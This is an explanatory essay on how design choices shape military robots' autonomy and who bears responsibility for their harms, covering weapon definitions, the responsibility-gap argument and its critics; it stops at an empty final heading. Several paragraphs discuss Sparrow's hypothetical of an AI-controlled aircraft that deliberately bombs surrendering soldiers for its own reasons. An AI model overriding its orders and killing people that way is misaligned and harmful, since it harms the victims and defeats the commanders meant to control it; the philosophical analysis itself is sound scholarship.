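# How design choices shape a military robot's autonomy and who is responsible for what it does

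## What autonomy and responsibility mean for a military robot

A military robot is a machine that armed forces use to sense part of the world and act on it, whether or not a person is steering at the time. Examples include reconnaissance drones, mine-clearing vehicles, and guns and missile launchers that fire on incoming threats. Since about 2007, philosophers have argued over who, if anyone, is responsible for a killing when an armed robot selected the target itself, and states have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. Much of the argument depends on what "autonomous" and "responsible" mean. Each word has several meanings, so people who agree about how a weapon works can still misunderstand each other.

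### A loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Unlike pure software, robots have bodies. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as physical machines that sense their surroundings through sensors and exert force on them through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. A rule turns the sensor readings into movement.

An air-defence battery guarding an airfield, for example, has a radar, a computer, a missile launcher and a crew. The radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The computer uses successive echoes to build a track, a running estimate of an object's position, height, speed and heading. It then compares the track with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that its designers built it to treat as a target. The profile might be "fast, falling steeply, and giving no friendly identification signal". If the track fits the profile and the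 crew has set the battery to a mode that permits firing, the launcher fires. The radar follows the missile and the object, the computer records a hit or a miss, and the process repeats.

"Deciding" is shorthand for the middle step. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft paper, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that machines only execute processes and make no decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. They also want the loop divided into more steps. Military planners often use six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a machine may do some of them while people do the rest. An air-defense battery can find and track aircraft by itself and still wait for a crew member to approve each shot. Lundgren and Wood think it matters which steps the machine performs, and they worry much less about a machine tracking an aircraft that a person has already identified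 than about a machine finding one and handing it to a person to track.

### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

Engineers who call such a battery autonomous mean that it can carry out a stated task for a stated time without human input. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes the essence of this machine autonomy as "delegating a task previously done by a person to a machine". Machine autonomy comes in degrees and depends on the task. The same battery might intercept rockets unaided for an hour but have no autonomy over where it stands or when the crew switches it on.

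Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a morally autonomous person as someone who acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour. Philosophers usually hold that only someone with this capacity can be blamed. Müller writes that responsibility implies autonomy in the philosophers' sense, but that a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any question of its own responsibility.

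Left in automatic mode overnight, the battery may destroy six rockets while the crew sleeps, so its machine autonomy for that task is high. But it cannot judge whether the war is just, recognize that an order is criminal, or refuse it. A soldier who loads missiles into the launcher, one at a time, on a sergeant's word does almost nothing without instruction, so by the engineer's measure she has less autonomy than the battery. Yet she can understand what the missiles are for and refuse to load them, and it makes sense to reproach her if she knowingly helps to shoot down an airliner. Running the battery unattended for longer would not give it these abilities or make it responsible in the way she is.

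Some philosophers think a machine could be responsible for what it does. According to the encyclopedia, John Sullins holds that a robot is a moral agent of a sort when nobody directly controls it, its behaviour looks intentional, and it fills a social role whose duties it seems to understand, as a robot nurse might. Daniel Dennett thought a computer could bear responsibility if it had beliefs about its own beliefs, which the computers of the 1990s did not. Most philosophers do not hold present machines responsible, either because machines cannot suffer and so cannot be punished, or because they do not understand the information they process. The battery would not qualify on either side of this dispute, since matching tracks to a profile does not amount to even an apparent understanding of duties.

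### Five things that "responsible" can mean

In October 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa fired five hundred high-explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) mention the accident in *Lethal Military Robots* while discussing when it would be unjust to blame a commander. The accident also helps distinguish several meanings of "responsibility".

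The malfunction was causally responsible for the deaths, as a storm is for a shipwreck. Causal responsibility does not imply blame.

An army that fields a gun like this also gives people duties concerning it. A technician has to maintain it, an officer has to keep troops out of its line of fire, and the manufacturer has to build it to the agreed standard. Müller describes a similar arrangement for road traffic, where the car maker is responsible for the vehicle's safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the state of the road. People have role responsibilities of this kind before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing ever does.

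Accountability is the obligation to explain an accident to a superior, an inquiry or the victims' families, and an officer may owe a full account of an event in which she did nothing wrong. Blame is the further judgement that a person acted badly and deserves reproach. Legal liability means having to pay or face punishment under the law. Either blame or liability can exist without the other, since a court may order a manufacturer to compensate the victims of a defective product without finding that anyone behaved badly, and a careless act may break no law.

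Some writers use these words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that a machine can be accountable without being responsible, as a dog can. We do not hold a dog morally responsible for the damage it does, but we correct it, and people can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that treating the program as a moral agent draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. Her objection has merit for weapons, because what Floridi and Sanders describe is repair. Reprogramming the South African gun would not give an inquiry anyone to question about why the soldiers died.

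### When blame is fair

A person can cause harm, hold a relevant post and owe an explanation without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions that most accounts of blame share. The person must have had some influence over the outcome (the control condition), must have been able to know what might follow (the knowledge condition), and must have been free to act otherwise. Royakkers and Olsthoorn treat freedom as part of control, reasoning that someone acting under duress is not in control of what she does. Most of the dispute over robots concerns the control and knowledge conditions.

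To apply the control condition, we have to specify a time. Suppose a commander puts the battery into automatic mode at noon, and seven minutes later it fires on a friendly aircraft. She may have had no chance to stop it in the seconds before launch, but at noon she could have left the mode off or switched it on for a narrower sector of sky. If we look only at the moment of firing, we will conclude that she had no control, even though she had a good deal of it earlier.

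Influence can also be spread thinly across many people. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated, found it hard to place the blame on any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Many of those involved had some influence, because they could have acted differently, but it is hard to find the right person to hold responsible.

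The knowledge condition has a similar complication. Royakkers and Olsthoorn stress that "knowingly" covers what people should have known as well as what they did know. An officer who never read the manual cannot use her ignorance of its warnings as an excuse. What people ought to know also changes with experience. The encyclopedia recounts the case of a programmer who lost control of an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, because it spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would now accept his failure to foresee this as an excuse, but in 1990 Batya Friedman asked whether it was acceptable at the time, when hardly anyone had experience with worms. By the same reasoning, the first unit to field a new weapon may have an excuse that later units lack, provided the first unit reports what happened.

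Everyone involved with a weapon might conceivably fail to meet one or the other of the conditions for responsibility. This is the worry behind the term "responsibility gap", which refers to a harm that someone ought to answer for but that no one can fairly be blamed for.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Whether the worry is justified depends on which weapons it is about. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The 2023 version covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a supervisor can override. The battery in automatic mode therefore qualifies even if a crew member is ready to stop it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn would call the battery semi-autonomous if a person had to act before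 it selected or engaged a particular target.

The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group now has its own definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote. It is a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect while its human operator does nothing. This is close to the American definition but adds the requirement that the effect be deadly.

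The chair's remarks shortly before adoption, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript, settle two questions about the definition. The first is whether it depends on a system's capabilities or its intended use. It depends on capabilities; the group considered proposals based on the designers' purpose or the system's primary function, and did not adopt them. The second is who determines the targets. If an officer tells the battery to engage a particular formation she has identified, she has determined the group of targets herself, and the text treats that case separately. If she tells it to engage anything that fits the profile of a cruise missile, the system stays within the definition, because it determines which objects to attack even though a person wrote the profile.

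Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and others among the delegations that thought the word "lethal" unnecessary, partly because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. Lundgren and Wood agree that lethality depends mostly on use, giving the example of a household hammer. They add that the phrase "capable of" includes weapons built only to hit objects, since debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town. The chair called the wording a "working characterization", and Türkiye said for the record that it regards the wording as descriptive.

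The United Kingdom once defined autonomy much more narrowly than the United States. Its Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, it said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Both statements could be true because almost no system that anyone owned met the definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was the definition's purpose. In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with one that used a less demanding definition, though still a narrower one than the American.

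Their larger complaint is that neither approach sorts weapons usefully. The American wording covers missile interceptors, landmines, and missiles that home in on radar emissions, all of which have existed for decades. Read literally, it also covers combat dogs. More demanding definitions cover too little. Lundgren and Wood's main example is a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its internal states to reach a goal, and may also be able to change its transition rules, which govern how it passes from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood reply that an agent must be able to take responsibility, so only science-fiction weapons would qualify. They add that a weapon that altered itself in the field could not pass the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

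The criticism is partly unfair. As Müller notes, several authors borrow "agent" from software engineering, where no question of responsibility arises, and Taddeo and Blanchard make rule-changing optional. A computer changes its internal state every time it updates a radar track. On that reading, their definition would cover a fair number of existing weapons. The British definition of 2017 is the better example of one that covers almost nothing.

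The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects arguments about responsibility. A critic might claim that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible for the deaths they cause. On the American definition, this claim has to hold for landmines. But the officer who orders a minefield controls where the mines go and can foresee that they will explode under whoever steps on them, so she seems to meet both conditions for blame. The critic would then have to say what further feature of a weapon leaves no one responsible. If the definition instead requires a weapon that rewrites its own rules after launch, foresight and control are already in doubt, and the critic's conclusion nearly follows from the definition alone. A ministry using the British wording of 2017 could have accepted the critic's claim without changing any of its weapons, because none of them would have counted as autonomous.

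Lundgren and Wood propose a short base definition to which the user adds which functions the machine performs alone, at what level of autonomy, and whether against people or objects. They include "if properly functioning" in the base because, on a strict reading, a weapon that has broken down no longer "can" select targets, so the rules would no longer cover it just when someone needed to apply them. For the battery, the entry might read "finds, tracks and engages without human input, against incoming missiles". That doesn't establish who is to blame, but it shows where to look: at whoever wrote the missile profile, whoever switched on automatic mode, and what each of them could have known about the aircraft that might fit the profile.

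## The argument that an autonomous weapon leaves no one responsible

The air-defence battery's target profile stays the same all night unless someone edits it. The term "responsibility gap" comes from an argument about machines that rewrite their own rules as they work, with only a passing mention of weapons. The same worry later became a case against autonomous weapons, in an argument about what a just war requires.

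### Machines that change their own rules

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, normally in a manual. The operator, by switching it on, accepts responsibility for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

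Matthias thinks that machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. One of his examples is lift software in an office tower that tries out different ways of positioning the lifts and adjusts its settings to the traffic. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But it could not have predicted this delay, because the software learned the settings that caused it from the building's traffic after installation. The manufacturer also could not have designed out all such errors, since the software learns by trial and error.

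The general argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are operating.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of such a machine can predict or control everything it does.
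4. So there is no one whom we can fairly hold responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias calls for law and morality to adapt to these machines rather than for people to give them up. He thinks planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are impossible without them. For most of the paper, he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, unlike many of his critics.

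The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The manufacturer of the lifts can't foresee this executive's delay, but it knows that some passengers will wait too long, because its method guarantees errors. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against error. But the knowledge condition requires only that a person could have known what might follow. We blame a driver who races through a village and hits someone, even though she couldn't have known whom she would hit. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. For weapons it may be the main point, since someone decides to field the weapon and can ask beforehand how often it goes wrong.

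The delay may also simply be an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, he says, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Most people could accept that for a lost vehicle, and perhaps for a missed meeting. Anyone who objects to the same outcome when a machine kills someone needs a further premise about killing.

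### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) supplies that premise. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The machine does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, but its reasons do not justify the attack. We would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

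Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths of enemies killed in it. He argues that killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rule also has a practical basis, because an army cannot prosecute war criminals it cannot identify. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, so a weapon breaks the rule only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

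He then considers who might be responsible for the bombing. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, especially if it learns from experience. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

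The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because she sent the weapon out knowing that it might go wrong. Sparrow compares her to an officer who orders long-range artillery fire and is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. He says this comparison might be close enough if autonomy were only unpredictability. But people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells, so Sparrow takes autonomy to mean instead that the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it. He concludes that once the machine is really choosing its own targets, it is unfair to hold her responsible for the deaths.

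The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. For a robot to qualify, we would have to feel that we had wronged it if we punished it and then learned it was innocent. He doubts that machines will ever be like this. If they were, they would be moral persons, and sending them to die in place of soldiers would be no better morally than sending the soldiers.

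An army could still declare the officer responsible by rule. Sparrow thinks this would risk punishing her for something she did not control, while leaving no one responsible would wrong the victims. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, but exempts existing ones, which he regards as similar to artillery. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but armies would face pressure to drop the requirement because combat is fast and radio links are vulnerable.

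### What Sparrow means by "autonomy"

Sparrow uses "autonomous" in several ways. He applies it to fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after launch (machine autonomy), and says they raise no new ethical questions. The weapons that worry him have something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them in light of experience. A *fully* autonomous agent has also chosen its own ends by reasoning, which is close to moral autonomy.

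Sparrow's case for excusing the programmers and the officer relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else is responsible for what it does. This is somewhat plausible for moral autonomy. If a competent adult soldier decides to murder a prisoner against orders, the crime is hers and not her sergeant's. But the principle is not plausible for a missile that merely steers itself. Yet Sparrow excuses the machine because it is not a full moral agent. He seems to treat the weapon as morally autonomous when judging whether the officer is responsible, but as a device when judging whether the weapon is.

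Sparrow answers this difficulty with the example of child soldiers. Children make real choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children don't understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks advanced robots will be in the same position, with enough autonomy to excuse other people but too little to be responsible themselves.

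He is claiming that an agent's autonomy starts to excuse other people before the agent has enough of it to be responsible itself, so he is not just using one word in two senses. But apart from the comparison with children, he gives little reason to believe this, and he admits that the sense in which the robot "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. The principle is also too strong for ordinary adults, as he concedes in a footnote, because other people may share responsibility for an autonomous act by assisting it or creating the circumstances for it.

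Sparrow could base his argument solely on the officer's inability to predict and control the weapon, without appealing to reasons and ends. The argument would then require only that the weapon have machine autonomy. But the comparison with artillery would apply again, and it supports holding the officer responsible.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison with children. They agree that a child's act can leave no one fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller think responsibility is clear when the Lord's Resistance Army abducts and arms children in central Africa. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, and so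 are the adult lieutenants who took part. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. An officer who sends out a nearly competent robot is negligent in the same way.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's comparison, but it applies only to negligent deployments. Suppose engineers had tested the robot for years and found that it attacked the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Sending it out might not be negligent, and then this answer would not identify anyone to blame for the attack on the surrendering column.

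### Liability and professional duty

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Johnson (2014) reports in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that Santoro and colleagues reject this assumption in *Learning robots interacting with humans*. They accept that people have a limited ability to predict what a learning robot will do, because the robot learns successfully only if certain conjectures about its situation are true. But they point out that societies already have many ways of assigning responsibility without asking who was in control.

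Johnson's example is strict liability, under which a person or company must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A firm that blasts rock, for instance, may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it set the charges. Johnson also cites work by Peter Asaro on how existing rules, such as product liability and the law of agency, might apply to robots that learn. Matthias himself later proposed criteria for a purely legal responsibility for intelligent machines in *From coder to creator* (2009).

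Under strict liability, a society can always find someone to pay, but that person may not be to blame. Sparrow asked for someone to answer for a war crime, and compensation from the manufacturer to the dead soldiers' families would not meet that demand. Strict liability might still do some good because, as Simpson and Müller note, someone who is liable for every wrongful death has a strong incentive to prevent such deaths.

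Strict liability still involves some control. The firm could not prevent this particular crack, but it chose to go into blasting, much as the battery's commander chose at noon to switch on automatic mode. The philosopher Himmelreich, who explains a commander's responsibility in terms of control, looks at cases where she has a real choice whether to deploy the weapon, and only deploying it risks harm. That kind of control can support blame as well as liability, if taking the risk was wrong.

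In Johnson's account, *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) holds engineers responsible for the robots they make, even if they cannot control them, because this responsibility is part of being an engineer. On this view, disowning a robot would be a serious breach of professional conduct, as it would be with any other dangerous product.

This is a form of role responsibility, and it establishes more than Sparrow allows. An engineer who skipped tests or hid a known fault deserves blame for what follows, however much the robot has learned since. An engineer who did everything her profession asks and warned the army about the remaining risk still has a duty to investigate the bombing, explain it and fix the robot. If she refuses, she deserves blame for that, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame for the deaths.

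### An officer who accepts the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his reasons for excusing the programmers and the machine, but they think he overlooked that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. They propose requiring anyone who becomes president or takes a top command to agree publicly to accept blame and punishment for whatever the army's autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Their precedent is the ship's captain, who answers for her officers' conduct even when no clear causal chain connects her to it. They expect such a leader to insist on thorough testing, and they say the army should not deploy the robots if no one will accept this responsibility.

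An army might do well to adopt such a rule, but that wouldn't settle whether the person who signs deserves the blame. If a man guarantees his brother's loan and the brother defaults, the bank can fairly demand the money from the guarantor, though it would be odd to blame him for the default.

Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this kind of objection, which they say assumes that a person must have caused an act, or have some other real connection to it, to be morally responsible for it. They reply that we don't have to accept this assumption and might be wise to drop it for automated warfare. But they argue mainly that dropping it would be useful, which supports a rule about whom to punish better than a claim about what anyone deserves. They also accept that praise would transfer along with blame. If a robot showed mercy to a wounded enemy, a general who had nothing to do with the mission would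 get the moral credit, which is hard to believe.

In practice, the person who signs would usually be the one who decides whether to deploy the robots. If she deploys them knowing that they may kill people who are surrendering, she may deserve blame for taking that risk even if she signed nothing. If someone else deploys them and she cannot prevent it, her signature makes her a guarantor, like the brother. In both cases, the signature can settle who will be punished, but it can't add to the blame she deserves for her conduct.

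### Deaths that are no one's fault

Most of these replies try to find someone to hold responsible for each wrongful death, but Simpson and Müller argue that there isn't always someone to blame. They compare robots with bridges. An engineer designs a bridge to a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. An official inspects the bridge, and drivers must obey the posted weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when the limit was five tons, the engineer or the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in three hundred years, and guarding against such floods would have taken resources that people needed more elsewhere, no one is to blame for the deaths.

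The same reasoning would apply to an armed robot. Public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and officers would use the robot only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, the robot might still kill one civilian for every hundred combatants. Those deaths would be tragic, but no one would be to blame for them. Someone could still be liable, however. In Simpson and Müller's example, a company that sells a malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients it makes hallucinate, even though the company was right to sell it.

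One objection is that a country with robots protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply with a numerical example partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, for 40 expected deaths. A government could cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths would fall to 11, but the million could fairly object that they were being sacrificed for everyone else. If the government instead removed the risk for 10 million people and halved it, to 1 in a million, for the rest, expected deaths would fall to 10. Some people would gain more than others, but no one would be worse off.

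Simpson and Müller think that robots could be like the policy that makes no one worse off, on two conditions. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Whether robots can meet the first condition is an open question. Simpson and Müller cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin as expecting that they will and Noel Sharkey as expecting that they won't.

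This reply is the most convincing one for weapons like the air-defence battery, whose goals come entirely from people. It fits Sparrow's example less well. He stipulated that the aircraft had not malfunctioned, and the idea of a tolerable failure rate does not obviously apply to a machine that understood the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them for reasons of its own. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, makes this objection. It also points out that the robots Simpson and Müller describe, such as one that attacks only pickup trucks carrying heavy guns, differ only in degree from the Phalanx, a gun system that can already fire automatically at objects with the right size, distance and speed. Finally, it imagines a battalion so well trained that it meets both of Simpson and Müller's conditions, and argues that the battalion's excellent record would not excuse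 a soldier in it who committed a war crime.

That comparison works because the soldier is a moral agent. It would apply to Sparrow's aircraft only if the aircraft were also a moral agent, or nearly one. The essay accepts Simpson and Müller's framework as sufficient for current weapons and those likely to appear soon.

A supporter of Sparrow could still say that the dead civilians' families deserve an answer. Simpson and Müller reply to the broader complaint that killing by robot is disrespectful by saying that such judgments depend partly on convention, and that people may get used to robots as they got used to artillery. But families who were entirely used to robots could still want to know why their relative died. A regulator could tell them what standard it set and why, which would be accountability without blame. Well-run regulation could be enough if Sparrow's premise requires only someone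 who can explain and justify the risk. It would not be enough if he requires someone who deserves punishment for every wrongful killing, but then he would need to explain why anyone must deserve punishment when the risk was justified.

### Punishing the robot

The Gradient's essay considers blaming the weapon itself, an option most writers dismiss. It argues that robots able to work among people will have to learn from moral criticism. Future military robots could therefore have what it calls machine guilt, an internal state that registers that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and makes it evaluate similar actions differently. Part of the purpose of blame is to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge a wrong, so the essay claims that a robot that could do this would deserve blame within its area of competence. We could then disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation, which would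 be punishment in every respect except that the robot would feel no pain.

Sparrow would say that the missing respect is essential. The essay replies that our good reasons to punish people, such as deterring others, teaching the offender and restoring trust, don't require pain for its own sake. This is a fair challenge because Sparrow largely assumes that punishment must involve suffering. It will not persuade retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did.

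A more serious problem is that, as the essay admits, engineers could instead design the robot to revise itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishing such a robot would be a roundabout way of repairing it, and as with the South African gun, repair would leave no one to answer for the deaths. The essay also says that robots with machine guilt are a long way off, so the proposal does not help with the weapons armies have now.

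People might nonetheless want to punish robots. The essay discusses John Danaher's worry that if the robot seems an unsuitable target, an angry public will look for a scapegoat among the programmers or manufacturers. In reply it cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had found only five items. Afterwards 65 per cent of the participants considered Robovie at least partly accountable, although the experimenters had been secretly controlling it. This suggests that punishing a robot could satisfy the public, but not that the robot would deserve it.

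People also decide what real weapons will be able to do and when to use them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. Johnson complains that even the replies to Matthias and Sparrow don't challenge the way of thinking that makes it seem possible for no human to be responsible for a technology.

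## The reply that people make a robot's autonomy

Johnson and her colleague Merel Noorman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing and responsibility, challenge that way of thinking by asking how a robot comes to be autonomous. Noorman and Johnson (2014) argue in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* that "autonomy" is a metaphor when people apply it to robots. Because of the metaphor, people often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box and don't examine its inner workings. They think the questions about responsibility change significantly once we look at how designers and developers understand autonomy and build it.

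### What the metaphor carries over

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and the Greeks used it of cities that made their own laws. When we call a person autonomous, we imply that she acts for her own reasons and is usually responsible for the results. Neither follows from the fact that a drone flies a route without a pilot. Official definitions can blur this difference. In 2012 a US Defense Science Board task force defined autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. This definition allows an action to count as self-governing when someone else has set its boundaries, but a city under such limits would not have been autonomous in the Greek sense.

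In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Johnson and Noorman warn that the word "autonomy" may lead people to conclude wrongly that a machine with machine autonomy can itself be responsible, or that the humans around it are less responsible than they were before.

A metaphor can be harmless, as when engineers talk about electric current. Calling a robot autonomous undermines the argument for a responsibility gap only if the argument depends on the borrowed meaning. Sparrow's argument does, because his principle for excusing the officer is plausible only if autonomy means moral autonomy. Matthias's argument depends on it much less, because he argues for a gap from how the machines work. Johnson reports that Matthias describes four types of learning system and explains how the designer loses control over each.

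### Three things engineers mean by "autonomous"

Johnson and Noorman's Technology and Society article lists three ways computer scientists use the word "autonomy". It gives each only a sentence, but a few examples are enough to work out which human decisions each use involves.

Some computer scientists use "autonomy" to mean high-end automation, in which a machine carries out a long procedure that people used to perform step by step. For example, a drone might take off, fly between points on a map and return. Someone has to decide which steps it performs, what weather it may fly in, and whether it circles, goes home or carries on with the mission if the radio link fails. If it carries on and crashes into a village, an inquiry can look for the person who chose that setting, perhaps years earlier and far from any war.

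Others mean that a machine can find its way using an internal model of its surroundings. A supply vehicle might store a map of a depot, compare it with what its sensors detect, and plan its own route. People choose what the map contains, how old it may get before the vehicle has to stop, and how the planner weighs a shorter route against a wider margin around obstacles. They don't choose the route itself, and nobody may be able to predict which way the vehicle will turn at a particular corner. If the vehicle drives through a tent that soldiers put up that morning, the obvious question is who allowed it to rely on a map from the day before.

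The last group mean only that the machine responds to its environment, using a program that links each sensor reading to a response. The air-defence battery is autonomous in this sense when it launches a missile at a track that fits the target profile. People choose the sensor, the profile and the response, but not which aircraft will turn up, so a programmer can know the rule exactly without knowing what the missile will hit.

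None of the three requires a machine that changes its own rules while operating, the kind that worries Matthias. Johnson and Noorman do discuss such machines, and say that people will understand a learning system at some level, even though they can't directly control it or fully predict what it will do in specific circumstances. The main question is then whether it is reliable and safe enough for its task. People also have to decide that, along with what the system learns from and whether it keeps learning after delivery. If an army stopped the learning before it fielded the weapon, Matthias's premise that the machine rewrites its rules in use would be false. The weapon might still surprise people, but it would be the same weapon that the engineers had tested.

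### A drone that lands itself

Johnson and Noorman's main military example is a drone that can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. People call this drone autonomous, but landing on a deck is very different from choosing whom to attack. The distinction mattered when they were writing because uninhabited military vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan had generally worked by remote control, with only limited automation for functions such as take-off and landing, according to CNAS's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015).

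Calling even the landing "autonomous" can leave out the operator's role. The drone may be able to land unaided only under normal conditions, so an operator may still have to monitor it and deal with irregular ones. Johnson and Noorman point out that she can exercise this responsibility only if she is continuously aware of the aircraft's status and able to understand it. After a crash, we can therefore ask whether her screen showed that the wind had risen above the limit, and how many other aircraft she was watching. People who think of the landing as autonomous are less likely to ask these questions. If the screen didn't show the wind, she may not meet the knowledge condition for blame, and investigators should turn to whoever designed the display and whoever accepted it for service.

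The drone, the operator, her screen and the rules she works under are parts of what Johnson and Noorman call a sociotechnical system, a set of devices and social practices that people have organized to accomplish a task. The system also includes the deck crew, the mechanics and the officer who decides when the weather is good enough. It may well include more people than a piloted aircraft would need. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) reports that, in the US military's experience, unmanned systems had not reduced the need for personnel as promised.

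Looking at the whole system brings in people we would miss if we looked only at the machine and its user. Johnson and Noorman give the example of a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver care by video. Its engineers have to make it safe, and its operators have to use it as intended. The hospital has to train the staff, and the representatives who bought the robot had to check that it would not disrupt other procedures. For a weapon, the equivalent of these buyers might be a procurement official who works far from any battlefield.

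What people owe others depends on both their tasks and what Johnson and Noorman (2014) call responsibility practices, the established ways in which a community understands, evaluates and distributes responsibility. These practices can be formal, such as military codes and court decisions, or informal, as when colleagues let a new engineer know what they expect of her. Both kinds support a soldier's duty to obey orders. *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* describes such practices as resting on a distribution of tasks. When the drone takes over the landing, for example, its operator no longer has to fly a good approach but has a new duty to watch for trouble. Someone has to tell her about this duty, train her for it, and decide what happens if she neglects it.

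People often disagree about these arrangements, and new machines revive old disagreements. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) treats responsibility for robots as the outcome of continuing negotiations, and describes the negotiations that drones prompted within the US armed forces. Pilots had to learn new skills and commanders had to develop new strategies, so the services had to work out again who was responsible for what.

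Johnson and Noorman want these negotiations to start while engineers are still designing the machine. Google had decided a great deal about how its self-driving car would behave before its road tests provoked much debate about liability. Early decisions can rule out later ones. If a drone's designers leave out a device that records its operation, for instance, an inquiry may be unable to work out what led to a crash, and any rule that depends on who did what will be hard to apply.

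### The two decisions behind a gap

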